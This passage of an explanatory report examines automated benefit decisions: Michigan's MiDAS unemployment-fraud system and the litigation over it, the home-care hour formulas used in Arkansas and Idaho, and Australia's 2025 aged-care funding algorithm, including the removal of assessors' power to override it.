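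The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed the rest and gave interim results in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, published the final count that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The count covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

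| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, reviewed by late 2016 | 22,427 | 93% | FOX 17 |
| Some staff involvement, reviewed by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |
| Decided by computer, final count | 40,195 | 85% | Michigan Talent Investment Agency |
| Passed to an investigator, final count | 22,589 | 44% | Michigan Talent Investment Agency |

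The share of computer-made fraud findings that the agency reversed fell from 93 to 85 per cent because the final count covered far more cases. If that count included all of the 2016 group, the agency reversed about three quarters of the other computer-made findings. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency reversed about 44,000 of all 62,784 fraud findings, or 70 per cent.

According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most people whose fraud findings were reversed had received benefits to which they were not entitled but had not meant to commit fraud. This is hard to reconcile with the interim results, in which 72 per cent of reversals involved wages averaged over a quarter. As in Robodebt, averaged wages alone could not show an overpayment. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed averaging, and the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly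 figures. The interim results covered only cases with staff involvement, which may explain part of the discrepancy with the agency's account.

The often-reported figure of 40,000 people affected by MiDAS has had several meanings. In early 2017 the agency used it for the number of people involved in roughly 50,000 cases. By August, 40,195 was the number of cases decided by computer, and the total number of people was 49,910. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) referred to $20.8 million in refunds to nearly 40,000 residents. Those residents probably include everyone whose fraud finding the agency had reversed, even if they received no refund. In both earlier reviews, only about one in eight reversals led to a refund, often because the agency had never collected the penalty.

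The state's Auditor General looked at appeals instead. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that, according to the February 2016 audit, judges had upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings they heard. The other 92 per cent were not necessarily all wrong, since *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program*, in The Hill, reported that judges reversed or dismissed 64 per cent and sent 22 per cent back to the agency. People with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal, and judges upheld only 21 per cent of the agency's decisions in cases that did not involve fraud.

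In 2015 the agency withdrew 8,500 cases from the judges' backlog for its own staff to check. They upheld 582 of the first 7,328, also about 8 per cent, according to FOX 17 (2015).

### Missed notices and lapsed appeals

People had the right to ask the agency to reconsider a fraud finding, then go to an administrative law judge, ask for a rehearing, appeal to a commission and finally go to court. But appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases, while nobody appealed another 62,784.

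Many people did not know they had anything to appeal. MiDAS often accused them long after they had stopped claiming, and the agency sent notices to old postal addresses or posted them in online accounts that former claimants had no reason to open. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. Teddy Broe learned of his debt after the appeal deadline, when it had grown to more than $8,000. He wrote to the agency in April 2015. The agency took his tax refunds in May and at first rejected his appeal as too late, but it reversed the fraud finding that November.

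The agency argued that claimants had agreed to check their accounts and keep their addresses up to date. Some plaintiffs were careless. Patti Jo Cahoo, for example, admitted deleting the agency's emails. The argument is stronger for someone still drawing benefits than for a person who had left the system a year or two earlier and received a generic email. It also does not explain why the agency did so little when the post office returned its letters, as happened repeatedly in Mendyk's case.

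Appealing on time did not guarantee protection either. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested within the deadline. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 while the protest was unresolved. The agency declared its findings void on 30 September, almost ten months after it issued them and three weeks after he sued. The backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

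A separate federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, led to a remedy that did not require people to appeal individually. Under a settlement announced in February 2017, the state agreed to review the automated system's fraud findings and suspend collection of the resulting debts. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency also agreed to send fraud decisions by post as well as email, obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and not collect while an appeal was pending. It had already adopted many of these practices, but the settlement made them enforceable.

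The review did not settle every case. WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* reported a complaint that the agency was still opposing people who had learned of the accusation more than a year late. In February 2019, about 500 people had yet to claim refunds.

### Bauserman and the limits of compensation

A refund did not make up for what people had lost in the meantime. Carr describes repossessed cars, foreclosed homes and bankruptcies. Bauserman filed a class action for damages in state court in September 2015, and the case took more than eight years to finish.

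The first dispute was over whether the plaintiffs had sued in time. People had six months to bring such a claim, and in 2017 Michigan's Court of Appeals ruled that the plaintiffs had filed too late. The state's Supreme Court disagreed in 2019, ruling that the six months began when the agency first took someone's property. That allowed Bauserman's and Broe's claims but barred that of a third plaintiff, Karl Williams. It also narrowed the class. Only people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before the lawsuit, could take part, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*. MiDAS had been running for 17 months by that date. Someone who lost a tax refund in February 2015 was excluded even if the agency garnished their wages that summer.

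The second dispute was over whether the state could be made to pay damages when no statute provided for them. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that it could. Justice Cavanagh wrote that a right without a remedy is not really a right. Courts can therefore award damages when the state violates its constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The ordinary appeal route was inadequate because it dealt with individual benefit decisions, while these plaintiffs were challenging how the agency had used MiDAS to take their property.

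Justice Viviano, joined by Justice Zahra, argued in dissent that only the legislature may create a right to sue for damages. Under that view, courts could still order officials to stop acting unconstitutionally. This is a serious objection about who should spend public money, but such an order would have done little for the plaintiffs. The agency had switched off the automatic decisions before Bauserman sued, and the order would not have compensated anyone. The majority assumed for the appeal that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so it did not decide whether MiDAS had violated their rights.

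The state then settled for $20 million. Judge Douglas Shapiro gave final approval on 29 January 2024 and praised "a 100 percent settlement or better" for the people the lawyers could represent within the Supreme Court's limits, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). The only objector at the hearing was a woman whose claim had been denied. Bridge Michigan reported just over 3,000 recipients, an average of at most about $6,700 each before legal fees. Tens of thousands of others whose findings the agency had reversed got no share.

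In the federal case against officials and contractors, the district court refused to let Cahoo and the other plaintiffs sue on behalf of a class, and a woman who tried to revive the class claim nearly four years into the case was too late. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit also ruled in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that two senior agency officials were immune. Earlier cases clearly required a hearing before the government cut off someone's current benefits. These plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits, and the agency took their money months or years after sending the notices, so no precedent clearly prohibited what it did. The time lag that had caused many people to miss their appeals therefore helped the officials in court. Claims against FAST and CSG were still pending.

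### After the switch-off

The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and had trained staff make them instead. A December 2016 law, which Gongwer identifies as Public Act 522, forbids fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer has identified.

Adding a person was probably not enough by itself. The agency later reversed 44 per cent of the MiDAS-period findings that had gone to an investigator. That was about half the reversal rate for findings made by the computer alone, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. Staff had used the same averaged wages and rules as the computer. The requirements to obtain weekly wage records and to contact people properly addressed those causes more directly.

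The agency kept MiDAS for other work, including calculating penalties, and later errors sometimes favoured claimants. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that a state audit found the agency had set fraud penalties too low at least 49.4 per cent of the time over 20 months, possibly forgoing $840 million. The auditors blamed incorrect programming. In response, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) pointed out that the failings were more than three years old and cited its ageing computer system.

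Overpayments from the COVID-19 pandemic led to another class action. A judge ordered the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency to stop collecting all overpayments on claims filed since 1 March 2020, including those unrelated to the lawsuit, according to the agency's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA* (2025). Claimants did not have to appeal to benefit from the pause. The agency did not admit liability in the preliminary settlement.

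On 9 November 2026 the agency launched a new platform, MiUI, which automates routine tasks so that staff can spend more time on complicated claims (Briscoe, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, 2026). The agency still uses fact-finding questionnaires, and some claimants may receive one because the changeover made their regular benefit certification look late. The agency has promised to review each of these cases individually and expects to excuse most of them (Daily Press, *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI*, 2026).

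## Home-care hours set by formula in Arkansas and Idaho

Formulas in Arkansas and Idaho decided how much care disabled people would get in the year ahead, whereas Michigan's software decided what people owed for benefits they had already received. If a formula allotted too little care, someone could be left unable to wash or eat that week, and paying them later could not undo the harm.

Both states ran their programs under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes that the federal government and the states fund together. A state can get a federal *waiver* to pay for home care for people who would otherwise qualify for an institution. Home care is usually much cheaper. *ARChoices*, a briefing by Legal Aid of Arkansas, the non-profit law firm that represented recipients, cites the state's estimates of the average cost per person: $18,170 at home and $50,100 in an institution.

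### How Arkansas replaced the nurse's judgement

For about 17 years, nurses from the Arkansas Department of Human Services assessed each person and decided how many hours of help a week that person needed with tasks such as bathing, dressing and eating. From 2013 the nurses used ArPath, an electronic questionnaire with 286 questions, but still chose the number of hours. The maximum was 48 hours a week in the program for older people and 56 in the program for younger adults.

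In January 2016 the state merged the two programs into one, ARChoices, and took that choice away from the nurses. They still asked the questions, but software then used a method called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) to sort each person into one of 23 groups according to their diagnoses, treatments and ability to manage everyday tasks. The department had set a fixed weekly allotment for each group, from six hours to 81. Nurses could not move anyone to another group to suit their particular needs, as Chief Justice Kemp (2017) explained in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, so they could not override the allotment. Australia later removed the discretion of its aged-care assessors in a similar way.

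Nurses scored tasks such as eating or getting on and off the toilet from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). Because each group had a single allotment of hours, a small difference in one score, or in how the software handled it, might have no effect or might move the person into another group and change their allotment.

Ethel Jacobs was 90 and bedridden, with advanced dementia and a feeding tube. Under the new system, the department cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35. She sued, and Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who invented the algorithms, examined her case for the trial. He found that the state's software had wrongly put her in a less severe group, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts*. The error may not account for all 11 lost hours, because people in the correct group could also lose hours when the formula replaced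 a nurse's decision. A nurse who noticed the error could not have changed her group.

The department would have struggled to find such mistakes itself. It relied on an outside company for the software. Craig Cloud, who ran the division responsible for ARChoices, and senior colleagues testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the department also admitted that it had lost the data it had used to calculate each group's hours.

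### Who lost hours, and the case against nurses' discretion

By May 2016 the change had cut hours for 47 per cent of recipients, or about 4,000 people, and raised them for 43 per cent. The rest saw no change. These figures come from a single review, and the department did not publish the size of the cuts or increases. By September 2016 nobody had qualified for the new maximum of 81 hours, which was higher than the maximum under either old program.

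Seven recipients who sued in state court in January 2017 had lost an average of 43 per cent of their hours, according to the figures from their complaint in Kemp's judgment.

| Plaintiff | Weekly hours before | Weekly hours under the formula | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley Ledgerwood | 56 | 32 | 43% |
| Louella Jones | 40 | 19 | 53% |
| Peggy Sanders | 48 | 21 | 56% |
| Marcus Strope | 56 | About 32 | 43% |
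| Winnie Winston | 44 | 22 | 50% |
| Dana Wolf | 56 | 37 | 34% |
| Michael Yarra | 42 | 33 | 21% |

Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, testified that she had gone without food because she could not prepare meals, and had sat in soiled clothing until her skin became irritated. Over roughly a year, about 100 people went to Legal Aid, most of whom had previously received at least 40 hours of care. The firm concluded that the formula had done the most harm to the most severely disabled people. That may be right, but people with large cuts are the most likely to look for a lawyer.

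The state argued that the old system had invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and that the new one was much more objective. This argument has some merit, since two nurses might well give different hours to people with the same needs, while a formula at least gives the same hours for the same answers. The Arkansas Department of Human Services has also written that federal officials approved ARChoices on the understanding that it would start using an objective tool to allocate hours.

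Recipients replied that the state had shown no evidence of favouritism, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. The large changes in hours, both up and down, would be expected if nurses had been inconsistent, but also if the formula measured need badly. The formula still depended on a nurse's judgement of whether a person needed "limited" or "extensive" help with a task. Legal Aid warned its clients that nurses sometimes rushed the assessment or recorded people as more capable than they were.

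Fries, who invented the formula, defended it as a research-based way to divide limited money. He did not think it mattered that few people could understand the algorithm, saying, "My washing machine isn't simple." But he had advised Arkansas to let existing recipients keep their hours or to adjust them gradually, and to give staff some room to change the results. He said officials had ignored this advice and called what they did "really stupid".

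### Rulings about notice

The first lawsuit, which Jacobs and Ledgerwood brought in federal court in May 2016, concerned what the department told people when it cut their hours. In July, Judge D. P. Marshall barred the department from reducing Jacobs's care during the case but declined to block the assessment tool, according to the docket in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). On 1 November he ruled that her notice had been inadequate and barred the department from cutting her hours until it gave specific written reasons. The order covered only Jacobs, but the department promised in court to correct its notices for everyone. Marshall rejected her other main claim, that the program lacked ascertainable standards, meaning rules definite enough for people to know what they must prove. Jacobs had died by July 2017, when he awarded $83,787.30 in legal fees and costs on behalf of her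 estate.

The second lawsuit challenged the grant of authority. Arkansas law requires an agency to give at least 30 days' notice of a new rule and to describe its substance or the issues involved. A rule is invalid if the agency has not substantially complied. The department's 2015 rulemaking packet was 242 pages long, and the proposed rule mentioned RUGs, but the public notice described only the merger of the two programs and a higher pay rate for personal care. In December 2015 Cloud wrote to recipients that the program's name was changing and that they would "continue to receive the same services". Officials also didn't mention RUGs to the legislative committee they asked to approve the rule.

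In February 2017 Judge Wendell Griffen of the Pulaski County Circuit Court temporarily barred the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs or cutting their hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November. On 14 May 2018 Griffen ruled that the department had not given proper notice of the rule and barred it from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule correctly.

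None of these rulings decided whether the formula gave people the right number of hours. The plaintiffs could prove that the notice was defective by producing it, and the law made the rule invalid as a result. To prove that 32 hours was wrong for Ledgerwood in a way the law prohibited, they would have needed a legal standard for the right number, and the department had lost the data behind its own standard. The Arkansas Supreme Court did not need to go further in 2017 because it was deciding only whether the plaintiffs were likely to win. It never reviewed Griffen's final ruling on the rule. In *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), it dismissed the department's appeal as moot because a new rule had replaced the old one.

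The procedural win protected all recipients at once, without 4,000 separate appeals. But the department could still bring back the same formula after giving proper notice, and it did so within five months.

### Five months without a way to award care

The department had no other approved method when Griffen prohibited the formula, so later that week it adopted an emergency rule to keep using it. State law allows such rules without public notice in cases of imminent peril to health, safety or welfare, and the department argued that Griffen's order had created such a peril. The judge suspended the emergency rule within days, called it "deliberate and calculated disobedience" and on 23 May found the department in contempt of court.

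Legal Aid thought the obvious fallback was to let nurses set the hours again. The department asked the federal Medicaid agency whether this was allowed, and on 12 June George Failla, a deputy director there, replied by email that it was not. He wrote that the waiver required an assessment consistent with the tool it named, that the agency had approved no alternative, and that it "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Kevin De Liban, the plaintiffs' lawyer, objected that Failla was answering a "very short and slanted" letter from the state. He pointed out that federal regulations did not require an algorithm and that nurses had used their discretion until 2016. But the old waivers had expired when ARChoices began, and the federal government paid about 70 per cent of the program's cost, which the state would have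 put at risk by ignoring the email.

On 11 June the department had 870 unprocessed applications, and 1,360 people already in the program were due for their annual assessment. By the time Griffen lifted the ban on 8 October, there were almost 2,400 unprocessed applications and more than 2,800 overdue assessments. The state could extend the allotments of people already in the program, though in June officials were still waiting to hear whether federal rules allowed this. New applicants, who were disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home, had no allotment to extend. The ruling was meant to protect people like them, but because of it many waited months for a decision.

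Much of this delay was avoidable. Griffen had found in February 2017 that the notice was probably defective, so the department had 15 months to readopt the rule properly while the formula still applied to everyone except the plaintiffs. After the May 2018 ruling, the department planned a permanent rule but dropped the plan in response to Griffen's remarks at the contempt hearing. In June it asked him whether it could start again, and it then took public comments and held five hearings around the state. Griffen could also have delayed the ban to allow time for this process, although recipients would have kept losing hours under an invalid rule.

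In April 2019 the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding 5-2. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that Justice Shawn Womack wrote for the majority that the department had complied with the order because emergency rulemaking was a lawful way to adopt a rule. Kemp dissented, saying that the department had produced no evidence of an emergency and had not shown that it asked federal officials about other methods before adopting the rule. Womack's reading fits the words of Griffen's order, but it let the department remedy a lack of public notice by adopting another rule that the public had no chance to comment on.

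### The replacement tool and the 2023 settlement

In December 2018 a panel of legislators approved a different method for awarding hours to replace the revived formula, and the department began using it in January. By April, Legal Aid had heard from about 30 people whom the department had removed from ARChoices because the new assessment rated their needs as too great or too small for the program.

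Three recipients sued because the department cut their home care while they appealed. Ginger Elder filed the case in May 2019, and Benjamin Taylor and Jacquelyn Dearmore joined in 2020. All three had appealed immediately and asked to keep their care until the hearing, but they went without it for several months. A federal appeals court refused to dismiss the case in December 2022. In a settlement that a judge approved in July 2023, the state agreed to pay each recipient $120,000, plus a total of $100,000 in legal fees and costs, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*.

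The settlement also changed the appeals process for the roughly 11,000 people then in the program. Recipients previously had to appeal within 10 days of the notice to be sure of keeping their hours, and they would owe the state for the extra care if they lost. Now care continues automatically when someone appeals on time, unless they opt out, and they have 35 days to appeal instead of 30. For someone who cannot get out of bed alone, this may matter more than a better explanation of the formula, because a mistaken cut need not take effect before a hearing officer reviews it.

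### Idaho's secret budget formula

Idaho's program for adults with developmental disabilities gave each person a yearly budget. An assessor working for a contractor interviewed the person and a relative or guardian, filled in an inventory of needs and typed the answers into a spreadsheet. The software started with a fixed sum, called the constant, and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives part of the 2011 calculation for a plaintiff known as K.C. Her constant was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought the budget to $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

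Some inputs came from a separate 20-page test booklet, the Scales of Independent Behavior. The assessor copied scores from it onto worksheets by hand and added them up. A difference of a few points could change the budget by thousands of dollars.

The software put the final budget straight into a notice to the participant, who then had to plan a year of services within that amount. A state employee approved or rejected the plan, but a hearing officer reviewing that decision on appeal could not change the budget. The state had once let people ask staff to reconsider the budget, and staff raised 62 per cent of those they reconsidered. It then abolished that process, leaving an informal review by one of two program managers, who could raise a budget only for "health and safety", a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined.

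In 2011 some people's budgets in Idaho fell by as much as 42 per cent. When Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), asked how the state had calculated the new figures, officials told him that the formula was a trade secret. He filed *K.W. v. Armstrong* in January 2012, and within weeks the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula, according to his account in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017). The state had built the tool itself, so it had no supplier's secrets to protect. When Eppink asked officials under oath how the assessment became a dollar figure, each of them referred him to somebody else. The court restored budgets to their pre-July 2011 levels and barred reductions until the state could explain them properly. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2015.

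### The data behind Idaho's tool

Unlike the Arkansas courts, Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled on the formula's reliability. Disclosure of the formula had allowed the ACLU to have experts test it, which Eppink said cost about $50,000. Much of the damaging evidence came from the state's own staff.

The department had started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010. It discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had an identity number that matched nobody in its systems, and others were incomplete or absurd, such as one with a budget of $24 million. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733. Winmill put the loss at 66 per cent, apparently without counting the first 1,300 records, but with those included it was 79 per cent.

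The state answered that the remaining sample was still statistically significant. But even a large enough sample can be unrepresentative if the missing records differ from the rest, and these differed at least by geography. The state's own analyst found that the region around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, probably because its record-keeping had changed. Winmill also thought that with so many known errors, there were likely others nobody had found.

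Officials estimated that the tool gave an inadequate budget to 10 to 15 per cent of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 of the approximately 3,600 people in the program. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget, but as Winmill observed, that does not help people whose budgets are too small. The department knew that it should recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so, and had never checked how many budgets were insufficient. One manager testified that lawyers had advised the department to stop testing or improving the tool during the lawsuit.

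Appeals could not make up for these faults. The department did not tell people why it had refused an informal review. It barred them from using the test booklet at hearings because a publisher owned the copyright, so they could not prove a scoring error. And 859 participants had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them. When asked how the department made sure that people without help could appeal, the manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

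In March 2016 Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix the tool, so he did not design a better one himself. He gave the state 90 days to produce four plans: to improve the tool and test it regularly, to define "health and safety", to let people use the booklet in appeals, and to find each person a suitable representative before confirming a cut.

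### A fallback that outlasted the deadline

The two sides settled, and Winmill approved the agreement in January 2017. The state agreed to build a new tool, with a target of 2019, and to keep using the old one in the meantime with a floor under each person's budget. According to Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, the floor is the highest budget the person has had since 1 July 2011, and the state pays trained representatives to help with appeals. Idaho therefore avoided a standstill like the one in Arkansas. New applicants get less protection because they have no earlier budget to set a floor.

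The state then chose a commercial assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale, after a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had compared three options. Nobody had asked whether participants could see its manual. The publisher refused to release it, and in August 2023 the court ruled that using the test while hiding the manual would be unconstitutional. The publisher stopped working with Idaho, which had to start its search again. The ruling was sound, because people cannot challenge a score without knowing how an assessor is supposed to arrive at it. But it undid years of work, and the state could have avoided that loss by settling the question of disclosure before it chose the test.

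In March 2025 Winmill found the state in civil contempt. It had missed a June 2022 court deadline, partly because it decided on its own to put off the new tool instead of running both assessments side by side during a period of extra federal funding. In his *Memorandum Decision and Order* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025), he accepted that the state had made serious efforts and ordered it only to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. He rejected a proposal from the plaintiffs that the state calculate budgets with the old tool only for participants who asked, because he thought the change would further delay a replacement. After 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements" that aim to reform whole departments.

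In November 2024 the court appointed a *special master*, an expert who is helping the two sides choose another assessment. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) describes the department as "back to square one" in January 2026, almost ten years after Winmill ruled against the old tool. It also presents an option to withdraw money that legislators approved in 2022 for new services under the settlement.

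## Australia's aged-care funding algorithm, 2025 to 2026

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has decided how much government-funded care an older Australian can get at home. A trained assessor interviews the person and an official signs the decision, but neither may change the level of ongoing funding the algorithm sets. Arkansas had earlier taken the same power from its nurses, using a formula that failed in court for lack of proper notice. Australia, by contrast, put most of its formula into published rules.

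The Support at Home program followed the Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety, a public inquiry that in February 2021 recommended a new aged-care program and a single assessment process. The health department built the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) for that process. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. The average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days.

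### From interview to funding level

The assessor asks about the person's physical, social and personal circumstances and enters the answers in the tool. If the answers suggest a particular problem, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 clinical instruments, which are separately validated questionnaires and tests. The version assessors trialled in 2023 included a mobility index, a depression scale, two incontinence scales and two cognition tests, one of them developed for Indigenous Australians.

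The algorithm then considers the person's needs in three layers, according to documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law. The first layer is what the person can and cannot do. The second is how well their needs are already being met, so two men who cannot shower alone may differ if one lives with a partner who helps. The third is "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help. The algorithm assesses this layer using regression equations, statistical formulas that give each factor a weight.

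The result is one of eight ongoing levels of Support at Home, a place in the separate Commonwealth Home Support Program, or a finding that the person is not eligible for ongoing help at home. Another algorithm assigns people who qualify for Support at Home a priority category, which affects how long they wait for funding. *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026), an article on the aged-care news site HelloCare, describes a 91-year-old Melbourne man who died during a ten-month wait that the algorithm had treated as acceptable.

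### The official who signs

Section 6A of Australia's social security law treats a computer's decision as the department head's own. The *Aged Care Act 2024* instead keeps a person as the decision-maker but binds that person to the algorithm's output. An official called an assessment delegate approves someone's access to services under section 65 and decides their funding level under section 78. The delegate must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules made under the Act. Section 81-10 of the *Aged Care Rules 2025* sets the criteria for each level, and the department interprets it as allowing only the ongoing level that the algorithm gives.

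The minister can change the formula without a new Act. On 30 January 2026, three months after the program began, Sam Rae, the Minister for Aged Care and Seniors, used the *Aged Care Legislation Amendment (2026 Measures No. 1) Rules 2026* to amend the rules on classification, priority and the allocation of places. But the rules do not contain the whole formula. In October 2025 a department official wrote in an email that the rules set out the first two layers but not the regression equations. Nobody could therefore work out their own level from the rules alone.

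The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing also controls assessors through guidance and contracts. Their employers must follow its *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) and hold five-year contracts worth a combined A$1.5 billion. The department told these employers that it would monitor overrides as part of managing the contracts, but promised to be "supportive and educational" while everyone adjusted. Even so, an assessor who disagreed with the algorithm now had to consider both the law and the employer's relationship with the department, its main customer.

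### How assessors lost the override

The government decided during the 2024–25 Budget process not to let assessors override the classification, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. Assessors received the detailed instructions much later. Department officials were still settling their explanation of the override on 14 October 2025, less than three weeks before the program began, and were discussing example cases on 19 and 20 October.

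On 31 October, the day before the new Act took effect, the department released version 8.1 of its assessment manual. Assessors could now override the algorithm only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as restorative care, end-of-life care and transition care. They were not to move anyone between ongoing levels, such as from level 3 to level 4. The department made no exception for Indigenous people, although it told assessors to consider culturally appropriate assessment tools.

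The department called this a clarification, but it wrote in its own talking points that the permitted circumstances were "now limited", which implies that they had been wider. It also prepared an answer to a question that began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". HelloCare (2026) described the change as the removal of an override function. The change took power away from assessors who had been free to correct a level that looked wrong, even if the department was right about what the new law required.

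The software kept the override function and would prompt assessors who used it to give a reason. The department would review how often they did so. But it had just told assessors not to use the function for ongoing levels, so the count could no longer measure how often they disagreed with the algorithm. If assessors had been free to override, their recorded reasons would have shown the department where the formula was failing.

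### What the 2023 trial tested

When the department defended the algorithm, it often cited the "over 22,000 assessments" behind it. Assessors completed these 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The department then hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to review the data.

Taylor Fry considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would operate alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25, but did not review the model itself. It wrote that it was prudent to run such a system for a period "without direct funding implications" before full implementation. During that period, the department could compare the algorithm's result with an assessor's decision about the same person, and no one would lose care because of the algorithm's mistakes. Taylor Fry also wrote that it had not examined whether the system would work well enough to operate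 without a human decision-maker. It urged the department to validate the data further and not to rely solely on its opinion.

The review found that assessors used some instruments far more often than others. The depression scale and the two incontinence scales were each completed by fewer than 3 per cent of the 22,002 participants, or at most about 660 people. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most participants had not met the criteria for using them. Assessors also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were. The total number of participants therefore overstates how much the department learned about some conditions, such as dementia. Idaho's defence of its home-care data had a similar weakness.

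The department collected much more data before the algorithm became binding. It told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). This partly follows Taylor Fry's advice. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

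The department says that it tested the tool on thousands of people, while Aged Care Guide, an information service for families, wrote that a Senate hearing had revealed that nobody trialled the algorithm before the rollout. The 2023 trial helps to explain the apparent conflict. It gathered answers to the tool's questions so that the department could develop the classification, which is different from testing whether the finished algorithm gives people the right level. Officials also told senators in June 2026 that the department had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm, The Nightly reported.

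### The case for a fixed result

The government's main argument for the algorithm is fairness. A standard formula gives the same funding level to people with the same recorded needs, whoever assesses them. If assessors could raise levels freely, people with a generous or easily persuaded assessor would get more, and because funding is limited, less would be left for others in the queue. The trade publication Aged Care Insite quoted an opponent of restoring the override who said that "unfettered discretion" would risk undermining fairness and slowing access to care.

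Fairness is a serious concern, and it was also the best argument for the formula in Arkansas. The concern about delay is weaker because a delegate already considers every case, and someone who cannot get a wrong level corrected at that stage may ask for a formal review, which also takes staff time.

Decisions are also less consistent than the fixed formula makes them seem, because assessors must use judgement to answer the questions. The department accepts this and calls that judgement critical to a good result. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reported that the department had attributed wrong results to the assessors' answers. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, said this "missed the point".

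The department's explanation is probably right in some cases. If an assessor records that a woman can dress herself when she cannot, correcting that answer may correct her level. But if every answer is accurate and the algorithm still puts her two levels too low, correcting answers cannot help her. An assessor who expects this may be tempted to exaggerate her disability to get the level that seems right. That would restore the assessor's discretion, but nobody could see or audit it, and the false answers would corrupt the data the department uses to improve the algorithm.

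### Critics, including some of the tool's designers

HelloCare reported that the tool's own designers had described some of its results as wrong, and Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* referred to an expert who had helped design the system and was unhappy with it. A designer may well support an algorithm as a guide for assessors but oppose making it binding. The inventor of the Arkansas formula took this position when he advised that state to let staff change some results.

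Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate, and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. This is only partly true, because assessors do not use all 11 instruments on every person, and independent errors can cancel out as well as add up. The greater danger is probably at the boundaries between levels, where one small error can change a person's funding for the whole year.

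Open Forum's other objections are harder to answer. It points out that no studies have examined how well these integrated assessments predict the services people actually need or what happens to them. It also describes how experts had used the assessment answers to score how much support a person would need. The algorithm may give systematically less funding than such experts would, and may underestimate needs that arise from poor cognition, safety risks or complex conditions. The sparse cognition data from the 2023 trial make this plausible but do not prove it. The department could test it by asking experienced assessors to set levels for a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results, then comparing the two.

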